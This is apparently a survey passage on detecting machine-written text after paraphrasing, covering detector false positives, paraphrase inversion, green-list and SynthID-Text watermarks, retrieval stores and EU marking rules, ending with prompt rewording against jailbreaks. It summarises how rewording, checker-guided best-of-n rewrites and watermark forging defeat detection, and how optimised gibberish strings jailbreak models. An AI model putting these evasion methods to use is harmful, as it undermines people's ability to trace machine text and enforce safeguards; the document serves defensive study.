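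Nobody can measure TV for real writing, because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that it would shrink as models improved. In support, they sorted tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in web pages with those in text by four sizes of GPT-2. The larger models' sequences were closer to those in the web pages. However, later evidence shows that a more capable model isn't always harder to detect. In Shill and Nandi's tests, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human writing perfectly, but on text sampled from MPT, an older model without chat training, its AUROC was 0.43, worse than guessing. The perfect score was on text generated by greedy decoding, which explains part of the gap.

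Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to one observation, and that an overseer may have many. Suppose that machine and human texts differ only in how often they contain a certain phrase, which appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones. TV is then 0.2, and a detector that looks for the phrase in a single text has an AUROC of 0.60. If it counts the phrase across 25 independent texts from the same source, its AUROC is about 0.93. With shares of 55% and 45%, which halve TV, it needs about 100 texts to do as well. In their theorem, the number of texts needed likewise grows with 1/TV².

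Schnell points out that the two results are compatible, because one concerns how close the sources are and the other concerns how much evidence the overseer has. A longer text can also provide more evidence, but only if the additional passages also differ between human and machine writing. The extra length can't make the best possible detector worse.

The number of texts available to test depends on the setting. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) contrasts a suspected bot, which an investigator can prompt repeatedly, with a student who hands in one essay. A teacher who has kept a student's earlier essays falls in between, because the student may have written some of them without AI.

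Paraphrasers built for evasion still defeat detectors. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained a paraphraser to imitate individual writers, and it evaded all nine detectors they tried on single texts. Detection recovered when they averaged scores over multiple texts, as Chakraborty and colleagues would predict. Recovery took more than 50 Reddit comments but only five blog posts, probably because the paraphraser was trained on Reddit and its blog posts were unconvincing.

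### Rewording the human texts too

Most robustness tests reword only the machine texts and compare them with unedited human writing. But honest people also use grammar checkers, translation programs and paraphrasers, so Shill and Nandi made the same edits to both kinds of text. They ran nine detectors, seven likelihood-based and two trained, on 720 machine and 1,440 human documents from each of two existing collections, RAID and DetectRL. One of the edits was a single pass of DIPPER, which had the following effect on Binoculars.

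| Measurement | RAID | DetectRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, nothing reworded | 0.854 | 0.96 |
| AUROC, only machine texts reworded | 0.935 | 0.97 |
| AUROC, both reworded | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Machine texts caught, unaltered | 74% | 73% |
| Machine texts caught, reworded | 68% | 78% |
| Human texts flagged, unaltered | 1% | 1% |
| Human texts flagged, reworded | 14% | 8% |

On the RAID benchmark, rewording the machine texts with the paraphraser DIPPER raised the AUROC but lowered the detection rate, and rewording the human texts produced many false positives. All three results follow from the fact that DIPPER rewrites every text to be closer to its own style.

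The machine texts in RAID come from 11 models. Before rewording, some scored as very machine-like and others as more human than most human writing. Rewording with DIPPER brought their scores closer together. The human-looking ones now scored as more machine-like than many of the human texts. This raised AUROC, which is the share of all machine-human pairs in which the machine text scores as more machine-like.

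The threshold for 1% false positives depends only on the few human texts with the highest scores. Before rewording, 531 of the 720 machine texts were above it. Rewording bunched the scores together, and more machine texts fell below the threshold than rose above it, which left about 490. DIPPER also made the human texts' scores more machine-like, so about 200 of the 1,440 crossed the threshold, compared with a dozen or so before rewording.

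The data-processing inequality explains why the most favourable figure in the table, 0.935, is misleading. If a paraphraser rewords both human and machine texts without knowing which is which, it can't increase the distance between their distributions, so the upper limit on AUROC can't rise. If it rewords only the machine texts, a detector can improve by recognising the paraphraser, but this helps an overseer only where honest writers never use a paraphraser.

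An individual detector could still improve when both the human and machine texts are edited, if the edit happened to suit it, but this seems to happen very rarely. Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and edit. When they edited only the machine texts, AUROC rose in 39 combinations, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. When they also edited the human texts, there were no statistically significant gains.

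Rewording raises false positives on human text more consistently than it lowers detection of machine text, at least for the stronger detectors. One version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20% of the reworded human texts on RAID and 14% on DetectRL. On RAID, all nine detectors caught fewer machine texts after DIPPER reworded them, and the detection rate of Lastde, another likelihood-based detector, fell from 41% to 18%. On DetectRL, five of the nine, including Binoculars, caught more machine texts after rewording.

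Other common edits, such as translation, can be worse. Translating only the machine texts in DetectRL into another language and back raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96. When the human texts were translated the same way too, the AUROC was 0.55, and RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts as machine-written. It could therefore wrongly flag the work of someone who drafts in Spanish and uses a translation program.

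Short texts cause problems even without rewording. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, but it did not flag more human texts. Binoculars was stable at every length.

### What false accusations cost

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which were written by AI and run through DIPPER before students submitted them. The school uses Binoculars with the threshold for unaltered text. If the RAID figures apply, Binoculars correctly flags 68 of the 100 AI-written essays. It also wrongly flags 9 of the other 900 if those students reworded nothing, or 126 if they all used DIPPER to polish their own writing.

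| Honest students who reworded their essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68 | 9 | 88% |
| One in five | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| All | 68 | 126 | 35% |

The school can't tell from the scores which row describes its situation. A flag is strong evidence in the first row but more likely wrong than right in the last, even though the detector and the cheating are the same in both.

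The share of machine-written essays matters just as much. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human-written and machine-written text. If half of all essays are machine-written, 95% of its flags are correct, but if 1% are, only 16% of its flags are correct. In the school above, if machines had written ten essays instead of 100 and all the honest students had used DIPPER, there would be about seven correct flags and 139 false ones.

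A school that expects honest rewording could set the threshold using reworded human essays instead. That would bring the false-positive rate for those essays back to 1%, but the higher threshold would catch fewer than 68 of the machine essays. The school would also have to guess which paraphrasers its students use.

### When the words are a machine's and the ideas are not

Those 126 flags are false only if the school allows students to reword their own work with a program. If the school forbids any use of AI, the flags are correct, and the detector has missed 774 other offenders. A detector can't determine which rule applies, but researchers have begun to measure the two cases separately.

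*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) sorts texts into five types: human originals, machine text, human text reworded by a person, human text reworded by a model, and machine text reworded one or more times by a model. It tests 11 detectors on single sentences and pairs of sentences. The detectors did much better on reworded machine text than on human text that a model had reworded. Even so, across PADBen's five tasks, Fast-DetectGPT never exceeded an AUROC of 0.79, and Binoculars stayed between 0.40 and 0.59.

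Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, found the same split in longer texts and measured it more cleanly. They took 1,800 human texts and had four open models write matching texts, reword the human texts, and reword the texts the models had written. The table shows the share of texts each detector flagged at a threshold set for 1% false positives.

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | RADAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
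| Machine text | 91% | 94% | 67% |
| Machine text reworded by the same model | 78% | 83% | not given here |
| Human text reworded by a model | 31% | 15% | 12% |

At the rates in the last row, a journal that forbids AI rewriting would miss at least 69% of it, and one that allows it would wrongly accuse 12% to 31% of the authors who used it. The 15% for Binoculars is close to the 14% that Shill and Nandi found with DIPPER, even though the models and texts differed.

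Reworded human text probably looks more human because the paraphraser keeps some of the writer's words, along with facts and ideas that a model would have been unlikely to choose. This suggests that detector scores depend on both where the content came from and how it is worded, so an overseer can't determine either from a single score.

Newer models may make the problem harder. *Humanized but Still True?* tested detectors on human passages from US government agencies and versions that models had rewritten in stereotypical AI prose. On the passages rewritten by 2026 models, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the human originals as more machine-like than the AI rewrites. Government prose is rather predictable, which may have contributed. Jev, a general-purpose model, did far better when asked who had produced the text. Its AUROC was 0.94 over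 all the passages and still 0.86 after a humanizer had reworked them. But flagging every text that Jev rated as more likely AI than human also flagged 24% of the human originals.

### The paraphraser's own style

The humanizer in that study was meant to make text look human, but it raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.54 to 0.65. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) similarly reports that light paraphrasing by a small general-purpose model added the model's own patterns to ChatGPT's text and made the text easier to detect.

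Paraphrasers differ in how they affect detection. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' Reddit experiments, the detector Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.79 on machine-written comments before paraphrasing. It rose to 0.83 after DIPPER and to 0.92 after TinyStyler, a program for imitating a writer's style, but fell to 0.68 after a plain paraphrase by GPT-4o mini. An overseer who has tested a detector against DIPPER has therefore learned little about how it will perform on text reworded by a chatbot.

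The researchers also tested StyleDetect, a detector that compares a text's style with 100 examples from the suspected source. Its AUROC was 0.98 before rewording, 0.89 after DIPPER, 0.87 after TinyStyler and 0.99 after GPT-4o mini. The examples gave it an advantage over the other detectors. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers gave the same examples to a detector that compared meaning instead of style, and its AUROC was only 0.73 before any rewording. Style seems to remain quite recognizable after ordinary paraphrasing, which is encouraging for an overseer who can guess which model wrote a text and get samples from it. It is also why avoiding machine-like words wasn't enough and the evasive paraphraser had to imitate particular people.

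### Three defences

The easiest defence is to clean up the characters before scoring the text. Invisible characters, look-alike letters and extra spaces change the text's appearance little or not at all, but they change the tokens a detector receives and can make its results very inaccurate. After Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human texts, a simple likelihood detector flagged 98% of them as AI-written.

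Their cleaning program brought that back to 1%. It restored every detector on RAID to within about 1% of its original detection rate when the text contained invisible characters. It recovered 90% to 100% of the original rate for extra spaces and 86% to 103% for look-alike letters. The program used a short list of 47 look-alikes. A standard list of 1,861 altered 15% of ordinary documents instead of 3% and increased false accusations for four of the nine detectors, partly because it changed some capital letters into different lowercase ones. An overseer should always clean the text, using a short list, but cleaning does not help against synonyms or paraphrasing.

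A more ambitious defence is to reword every text before scoring it, but this made Fast-DetectGPT worse at telling machine text from human text in a test by Shill and Nandi. The reason for trying it is that an attacker can prepare a document to get past a detector but can't control what the overseer's paraphraser will write. Shill and Nandi took 100 human and 100 machine documents, made five paraphrases of each and scored those. The average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human texts, so the gap between them shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. The AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when someone had already paraphrased the machine texts.

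An overseer who paraphrases a text before running a detector makes the same edit an attacker would, and the detector is left with the paraphraser's statistical pattern. Rewording is more promising when the detector keeps the original for comparison, because the evidence is preserved. Perrone and Romano describe a family of detectors that do this. They reword a text and measure how much it changes, since language models alter machine text less than human text.

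The third defence is to try to reverse the paraphrasing. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) collected texts and their paraphrases, and trained a model to recover the original from the paraphrase. Their system works in three steps.

1. A classifier decides whether a text is a paraphrase. If not, the text goes straight to the detector.
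2. The inversion model writes 100 guesses at the original, and the system picks the one whose style is furthest from the paraphrase.
3. The detector scores that guess instead of the text.

The researchers tested this on human text, reworded human text and reworded machine text, and counted reworded human text as human. They report an average relative gain in AUROC of 22% across seven detectors and three kinds of text. The average AUROC rose from 0.70 to about 0.82, and the Binoculars detector's AUROC on Reddit comments rose from 0.77 to 0.89. The system also helped when the researchers trained it on scientific abstracts and tested it on film reviews, or the other way round, so paraphrasers seem to leave patterns that carry over between subjects.

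Inversion can help a detector without violating the data-processing inequality, which limits the best possible detector. Real detectors fall short of that limit, and inversion can put evidence that is still in the text into a form they can use. Shill and Nandi describe their result as the opposite of the inversion result, but they tested a second paraphrase, which adds another layer of rewording. An inversion model has instead learned what the first layer usually looks like.

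Inversion still isn't ready to support accusations. Much depends on first judging correctly whether a text is a paraphrase. A simpler version of the system judged this by how much the inversion model changed the text, and on scientific abstracts it lowered the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.92 to 0.86. Human originals are also harder to recover than machine ones because their wording is less predictable. Most importantly, the researchers reported AUROC but not detection at a low false-positive rate, and the DIPPER results show that the first can rise while the second falls. A school would need to know how many honest students the system accuses, including those who had reworded their work.

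### What a detector report must state

Readers can often learn very little from the percentage a detector shows. As Schnell explains, "98% AI-generated" might be the probability that a machine wrote the text, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. To calculate the probability that a machine wrote the text, the developer must assume what share of texts in the population are machine-written, and that share may be quite wrong for a particular classroom. The report should state what the percentage measures and, if it is a probability, the assumed share.

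An evaluation of a detector should also give the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, with its margin of error, and the number of human texts used to set the threshold. Shill and Nandi used 720 human documents, so a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate depended on about seven of them. A developer who wanted to guarantee one false positive in 10,000, the rate Hans and colleagues use, would need far more.

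The reader then needs the results for edited text, both human-written and machine-written. Developers most often leave out the share of reworded human texts that the detector flags, yet in the school example this figure changes the meaning of a flag more than any other. Results should be separate for each paraphraser, text length and model that wrote the machine texts, because an average can hide complete failure on one of them. The report should also say whether the developer cleaned up the characters first, and whether human text reworded by a program counts as human.

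For Binoculars on RAID, a short report might read like this:

The threshold flags 6 of 720 unaltered human documents that we did not use to set it. It catches 74% of unaltered machine documents and 68% of machine documents paraphrased once with DIPPER. It also flags 14% of human documents paraphrased the same way, which we count as errors. The machine documents come from 11 models. All documents are in English and have at least 30 words. We did not clean up the characters, and we did not test paraphrasers built to evade detection.

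## Relying on a watermark or a stored copy after text has been reworded

A detector has to rely on unintended differences between human and machine writing. A company that runs a language model can get better evidence by planting a known pattern in the model's word choices or keeping a copy of everything the model writes. Both kinds of evidence usually survive light rewording but can fail if somebody rewords a short text several times. Their main advantage over a detector is that they rarely lead to false accusations against people who used another company's model to reword their own work.

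### How a green-list watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known text watermark. To apply it, the software running the model repeats four steps for every token.

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding token to produce a number, and uses that number to start a random-number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, such as a quarter.
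3. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token before turning the scores into probabilities.
4. The model samples a token as usual, and that token determines the next split.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If "big" is green, "large" is red and the model was equally likely to write either, it now writes "big" 88% of the time. But if the model was 99% likely to write a red word, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it still writes that word 93% of the time. The watermark therefore rarely changes names and fixed phrases, but it is also weak in text that offers few choices, such as computer code.

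The checker needs the key but not the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts how many tokens are green. For g green tokens out of T,

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

A writer who doesn't know the key will choose green-list tokens a share γ of the time. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a text's green-list count exceeds that expected share, so it is near zero for unmarked text. With a threshold of 4, about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would be false positives.

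That rate assumes that tokens are independent. If a human article repeats "Barack Obama" 30 times and that pair happens to match the watermark, the checker would count the same match 30 times, so it should count each pair only once. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) tested this correction in a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. It brought the real false-positive rate close to the theoretical one for long texts. On short texts, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 required a threshold near 4, compared with 3.09 in theory. Anyone checking short texts should set the threshold using samples of human writing instead of the formula.

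### What rewording does to the score

In a 200-word text, with each word counted as one token and γ (the share of green words expected by chance) set to 0.25, a person would produce about 50 green words. If 60% of the words are green, the count is 120 and z is 11.4, far above the threshold of 4. If a paraphraser cuts the green share to 32%, the count falls to 64 and z to 2.3, so the checker can't flag the text. But an 800-word text with the same 32% share has 256 green words, compared with 200 expected by chance, so z is 4.6 and the checker can flag it.

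Some of the excess of green words survives because paraphrasers copy phrases from the original. A new word is on the green list only a quarter of the time. A copied word counts as evidence only if the word before it has survived too, since that word determines the list. Changing "annual expenses" to "yearly expenses" therefore removes the evidence from both words.

Even so, light editing does little to remove a watermark. In one of the original paper's examples, half the vocabulary is green and a text of 1,000 tokens is entirely green. An attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens, which can turn at most 400 tokens from green to red. The text still has at least 600 green tokens, enough for a z-score of 6.3.

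If p is the green share after rewording, the average score reaches the threshold at a length of

T = z²γ(1 − γ) / (p − γ)².

The table gives this length for γ = 0.25 at two false-positive rates. About half of texts of that length would pass the threshold.

| Green share after rewording | Tokens needed, 1% false positives | Tokens needed, 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 45 | 150 |
| 32% | 210 | 700 |
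| 28% | 1,130 | 3,790 |
| 26% | 10,100 | 34,100 |

Halving the excess over 25% quadruples the length, just as it did for the code hidden in "big" and "large".

### Why 800 tokens can be enough and 300 too few

In their reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to remove the watermark from answers by rewording them, and offered gift certificates for the best attempts. The students kept the meaning well and weakened the watermark more than GPT-3.5 or DIPPER did. On average, the checker could still detect it given about 800 tokens of the reworded text, or roughly 500 words, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

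Sadasivan and colleagues were much more pessimistic about the same kind of watermark. They tested news-style passages of about 300 tokens at a false-positive rate of 1%. The checker caught 99.8% of the passages before rewording. One rewrite cut that to 80.7% with DIPPER and to 54.6% with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small chatbot. Two rewrites brought it below 50%, and five below 20%.

The difference in false-positive rates doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sadasivan and colleagues used the more lenient threshold. A stricter one would have caught even fewer of their passages.

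Length explains much more, because the 800 tokens came from several answers by the same student, put end to end. Each original answer was 200 to 300 words long, so a typical single answer would have been too short for a confident verdict. The students also worked on texts with an unusually strong watermark. The researchers had set the bonus at 4, twice their usual value, and chosen only answers with a z above 9. Results also varied widely between students. The watermark was detected in two students' text after about 250 tokens, while another student, a strong paraphraser, didn't submit enough text for a verdict.

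The number of rewrites explains most of the rest. Each rewrite breaks up some of the phrases that the previous one left intact. Suppose the first rewrite leaves a green share of 32%, an excess of seven percentage points, and each later rewrite halves the excess. After five rewrites, the excess is under half a point, and even a checker that accepts a 1% false positive rate would need about 53,000 tokens to detect the watermark, the length of a short novel.

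Repeated rewording loses some of the original content, but little enough that many attackers would accept the loss. Human judges rated 70% of DIPPER's first rewrites 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving content, but only 61% of its fifth rewrites. Another model's accuracy at answering questions about reworded passages fell only from 97% to 95.5%.

So both studies can be right. A moderator with months of posts from one account can probably detect a watermark even after the posts have been paraphrased, as long as the same model wrote most of them, but a teacher with one short essay can't count on detecting it.

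### Putting the watermark in the meaning

A faithful paraphrase preserves meaning, so some researchers have tied the watermark to meaning. In SemStamp, a program converts each sentence into a point on a map where sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and a key marks some regions as valid. The model redrafts each sentence until it lands in a valid region. A reworded sentence should land in the same region.

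Counting sentences instead of words gives the checker a much smaller sample, since a text of 800 words might have 40 sentences. If a quarter of the map is valid, the checker needs 21 valid sentences out of 40 to reach a z of 4. In a text of ten sentences it needs eight, so the check fails if rewording moves three of them into invalid regions.

Paraphrasers that work on the whole text cause another problem because they merge, split and reorder sentences. *AliMark* (2026) proposes a sentence-level watermark and therefore tests it against both whole-text and sentence-by-sentence paraphrasers. Its checker scores a text in many ways and keeps the highest z-score. Taking the highest of many scores also raises the result for unwatermarked text, so such a checker needs a higher threshold.

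Meaning-based watermarks also require a model that is free to choose what to say, which a translation model is not, because a faithful translation must keep the original's meaning. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that sentence-level methods such as SemStamp perform poorly on such tasks even before anyone rewords the text. The paper's own method spreads similar sentences across different regions, which helps with translation but makes the watermark easier for a strong paraphraser to remove.

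### Searching a store of past outputs

Retrieval compares a suspicious text with outputs the provider has stored, so the text doesn't have to contain a watermark pattern. The provider's system finds the most similar stored output and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

Krishna and colleagues tested this on two stores of 15 million outputs each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the system caught 97.3% of paraphrases for outputs in the style of old books and 80.4% for outputs in the style of Wikipedia. It needed about 50 tokens to work well and caught under a quarter of paraphrases with only 20 tokens.

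A search by shared words, with extra weight for rare ones, did better than a search by meaning. In a smaller test with the heaviest paraphrases of GPT-2 XL's answers, the search by shared words caught 97.8%, compared with 87.7% for the search by meaning. This is probably because a faithful paraphraser has to keep most names and technical terms.

Repeated rewording also hurts retrieval. Sadasivan and colleagues found that retrieval caught almost all the texts after one rewrite but less than 60% after five. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* points out that nobody knows whether the search missed texts that kept their meaning or the rewrites had lost it. The judges' ratings suggest that lost meaning is at least part of the reason, because they rated 39% of DIPPER's fifth rewrites below the top two marks for content, though those ratings came from a different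 set of texts.

The size of the store is a bigger uncertainty. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT had about two billion visits a month. Storing one answer per visit for a month would take only five terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk, but the store would be more than 100 times larger than the ones they tested. As the Wikipedia-style store grew from one million outputs to 15 million, detection fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. A larger store produces more accidental matches, so the provider has to raise the threshold.

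A store of any size can produce false matches when the model repeats or rewords text that a person wrote. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, the recitation enters the store and the system may then attribute Lincoln's speech to the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the training data to identify texts the model has memorised. The problem is harder when a student writes an essay and asks the chatbot to polish it, because the polished version enters the store and the student's own draft then matches it. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that a malicious teacher could deliberately cause a false match by having the chatbot reword a student's essay, which worked every time they tried it.

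Retrieval also raises privacy concerns that a watermark doesn't. The provider has to keep users' conversations, and anyone who can query the store can test guesses about its contents. Krishna and colleagues propose limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, answering only yes or no, and capping the number of queries.

Neither method alone covers much machine-written text. A store contains only one company's outputs. People who run an open model on their own computers add nothing to any store and can usually leave out the watermark. When a covered model did write the text, the better method depends on what was done with the text afterwards. In the comparison by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, searching the store worked at least as well as the watermark when GPT-3.5 or DIPPER had reworded a whole text. The watermark worked better when someone had pasted a few machine-written passages into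 a long human document, because the checker could look for the stretch with the highest watermark score.

### Whether any watermark can survive a determined attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* that there is a limit to how much a better watermark can help against repeated rewording. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the text clearly worse, and they proved that no watermark is strong if two assumptions hold.

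- The attacker has a way to judge whether a text is still a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from one good response to practically any other.

The attacker then keeps making changes and rejects any that lower the quality. The watermark must be rare among good responses, or the checker would often flag unwatermarked text. After enough changes the text is close to a random good response, so it probably has no watermark. The attacker doesn't need to have the key or even know which watermark the model uses.

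The argument requires the attack to preserve the text's quality but not its meaning. The researchers point out that for a student, another essay that would get the same grade is as good as a paraphrase. This makes the attack more general, but it also means the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who must preserve particular content, such as a set of instructions or a specific argument.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks. It lowered the green-list watermark's average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones. The researchers expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

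Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) disputed both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. To test whether edited texts end up far from the original, they took two responses to the same prompt, edited one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which response the result came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, with the hardest cases passed to stronger models. The researchers also compared automatic judges of quality with human judgments, and the best judge scored only 77% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy.

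They then attacked three watermarks with seven kinds of edit, from single words to whole documents. Volunteers reviewed a sample of the successful attacks and rejected those that had made the text worse. These results are averages over the kinds of edit.

| Watermark | Basis of the green list | Attacks that removed it | Removed without loss of quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KGW | Preceding tokens | 24% | 10% |
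| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 44% | 17% |
| Adaptive | Meaning, applied only where the model has a real choice | 10% | 4% |

SIR's designers intended it to resist paraphrasing, yet it was the easiest to remove. A watermark doesn't become robust just because it uses meaning.

The reply shows that the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to attacks of a practical length, but this is limited reassurance because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original. Every faithful paraphrase resembles its original, and Sadasivan and colleagues needed only five rewrites to hide most of their watermarked texts from detection. The finding about quality judges is more useful to a defender, but it may not last. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that better reasoning models could remove the obstacle they found, and models have improved a great deal since early 2025.

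The limit on detectors from the last section is less of a problem for watermarks, because it depends on how similar human and machine text are, and a watermark deliberately makes them differ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues add that existing detectors fail mainly because nobody can describe the difference between human and machine writing, whereas a watermark follows a simple rule available to the checker.

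### SynthID-Text and other recent tests

Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its own products. The software runs a knockout tournament among candidate tokens instead of favouring a green list, with scores that depend on a secret key and the preceding text. Winners tend to have high scores, so the checker recalculates the scores and looks for a high average. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) explains that the average for unmarked text is roughly normally distributed, so the checker can calculate how unlikely a given average would be without a watermark.

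In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested whether an open-source version of SynthID-Text and two green-list watermarks give results good enough for a court. They had a small model reword each text many times and kept only the rewrites that stayed close in meaning. Among texts the checker had originally caught, rewording removed SynthID-Text in 58 of 59 rewrites and the green-list watermarks in every rewrite.

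Those figures are less conclusive than they look, because the checker had caught only six of the 30 SynthID-Text originals, so the 59 rewrites came from six texts at most. It had caught nine of the originals with one green-list watermark and five with the other. Detectors in other studies catch nearly all unaltered text, which suggests that these settings were weak from the start. The test also provides no direct evidence about Google's own system.

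WaterPark (2025), a larger and more informative study that Tamim and Khan cite, found that SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. After one rewrite by ChatGPT, the detection rate was below 30% for all ten watermarks in the study.

Detectors also miss many reworded texts that carry newer watermarks. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) introduces a watermark for models that send each token through a few of many specialised parts. After one rewrite by a seven-billion-parameter model, the detector caught 34.9% of the texts from one such model and 57.0% from another. *OpenMarkX* (2025) compares two watermarks for open models. At a 1% false positive rate, detection was 25% for one and 32% for the other after one rewrite by a recent small model, and 12% and 17% after three. However, both had an AUROC of at least 0.84 in a separate test with DIPPER.

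In *OpenMarkX*, detection fell to between zero and 3% when the attacker had the detector or its key and could choose the best of eight rewrites. Sadasivan and colleagues found much the same with the green-list watermark, where picking the lowest-scoring of several rewrites cut detection from 99.8% to 4.0%. If a provider lets anyone check a text, attackers can use that access to test their paraphrases.

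### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can recognise. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. This requirement doesn't set a detection rate or specify how much rewording a mark must survive. California's SB 942 calls for a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but this applies to images, video and audio, not text.

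In June 2026, the European Commission published a Code of Practice on how to comply. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, says in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that the Code is voluntary and that the Act's transparency duties begin on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, providers normally need at least two layers of marking if no single technique meets all four requirements. One layer is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata.

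PLMJ, another law firm, reports that the Code describes a watermark as difficult to remove. The Code treats logging, the record-keeping behind retrieval, as well suited to text but not sufficient by itself. A watermark will therefore usually be the only required layer for ordinary chatbot text. In the tests above, one rewrite often hid more than half of the marked texts from detection. A provider could argue that nothing better is technically feasible.

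The Code may also make watermarks easier to remove. Under the draft, according to the law firm Kennedys, providers were expected to offer free tools that let outsiders check whether a system had generated a text. Honest readers need such tools, but an attacker could use them to test paraphrases until one goes undetected. Limiting the number of queries would make this harder, as it would with retrieval.

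### What a checker can conclude

Finding a watermark is strong evidence that some of the words came from the watermarked model. In the school from the last section, a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 0.03 honest students out of 900 on average. Binoculars flagged nine, or 126 if all 900 had used DIPPER. Polishing with DIPPER should hardly change the watermark's figure, because DIPPER doesn't use the key. The tests mostly support this. *WoE Wrote It?* reports that its checker flagged at most 1.1% of reworded innocent text, and Tamim and Khan found no false positives among 237 reworded controls for either green-list watermark. But their version of SynthID-Text flagged 5.4% of reworded human texts, so a school should ask for a checker's false positive rate on reworded human text before trusting it.

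If the honest students polished their essays with the watermarked model itself, the checker might instead flag all 900. It would be right about where the words came from, but as with a detector, a flag doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules.

A watermark can also be forged. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times to learn its green lists for 181 common words, and a person could then write text that the checker attributed to the model. The checker's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so forged texts nearly always scored higher than the model's own watermarked texts. Making each list depend on several preceding tokens instead of one makes the lists harder to learn, but tends to make the watermark easier to remove by rewording, since changing any of those tokens can change the list. Anyone who accuses a writer because of a watermark should consider whether someone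 had a reason to frame the writer.

The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence. If half the essays in a pile came from a watermarked model and the checker uses a threshold with 1% false positives, the detection rates that Sadasivan and colleagues measured give the following results.

| What happened to the machine-written essays | Detection rate | Chance that an unflagged essay is machine-written |
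| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| One rewrite by a small chatbot | 54.6% | 31% |
| Five rewrites | Under 20% | About 45% or more |

If nobody reworded it, an essay without a watermark almost certainly didn't come from that model. After five rewrites, a missing watermark barely changes the chance that the model wrote the essay, which was 50% to begin with. These figures also leave out models that have no watermark or use a different key. The same goes for a search that finds no stored copy. A checker who finds neither can report no evidence that one company's model wrote the text, but shouldn't certify that a person did.

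## Rewording prompts before a model or safety filter reads them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. An overseer can reword every prompt before the model or a safety filter receives it. The overseer then makes the last change to the text, which is impossible with a watermark. Rewording works well against jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of characters. It is much weaker against harmful requests in fluent language and instructions planted in documents, and attackers who know about the paraphraser can often evade it.

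### Exact strings and fluent requests

Some jailbreaks attach a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. A program finds the string by trying many small changes and keeping those that make the model more likely to comply. This search doesn't select for strings that still work when slightly altered, and most strings it finds stop working. *SmoothLLM*, a defence that scrambles characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results, relies on this fragility.

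Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared several such defences in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. Swapping characters in the prompt cut the success rate of optimised attack strings against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 53% to 1%. It also made the model's answers to ordinary requests worse. A judge preferred them to an older model's answers 74% of the time, down from 95% without the swapping.

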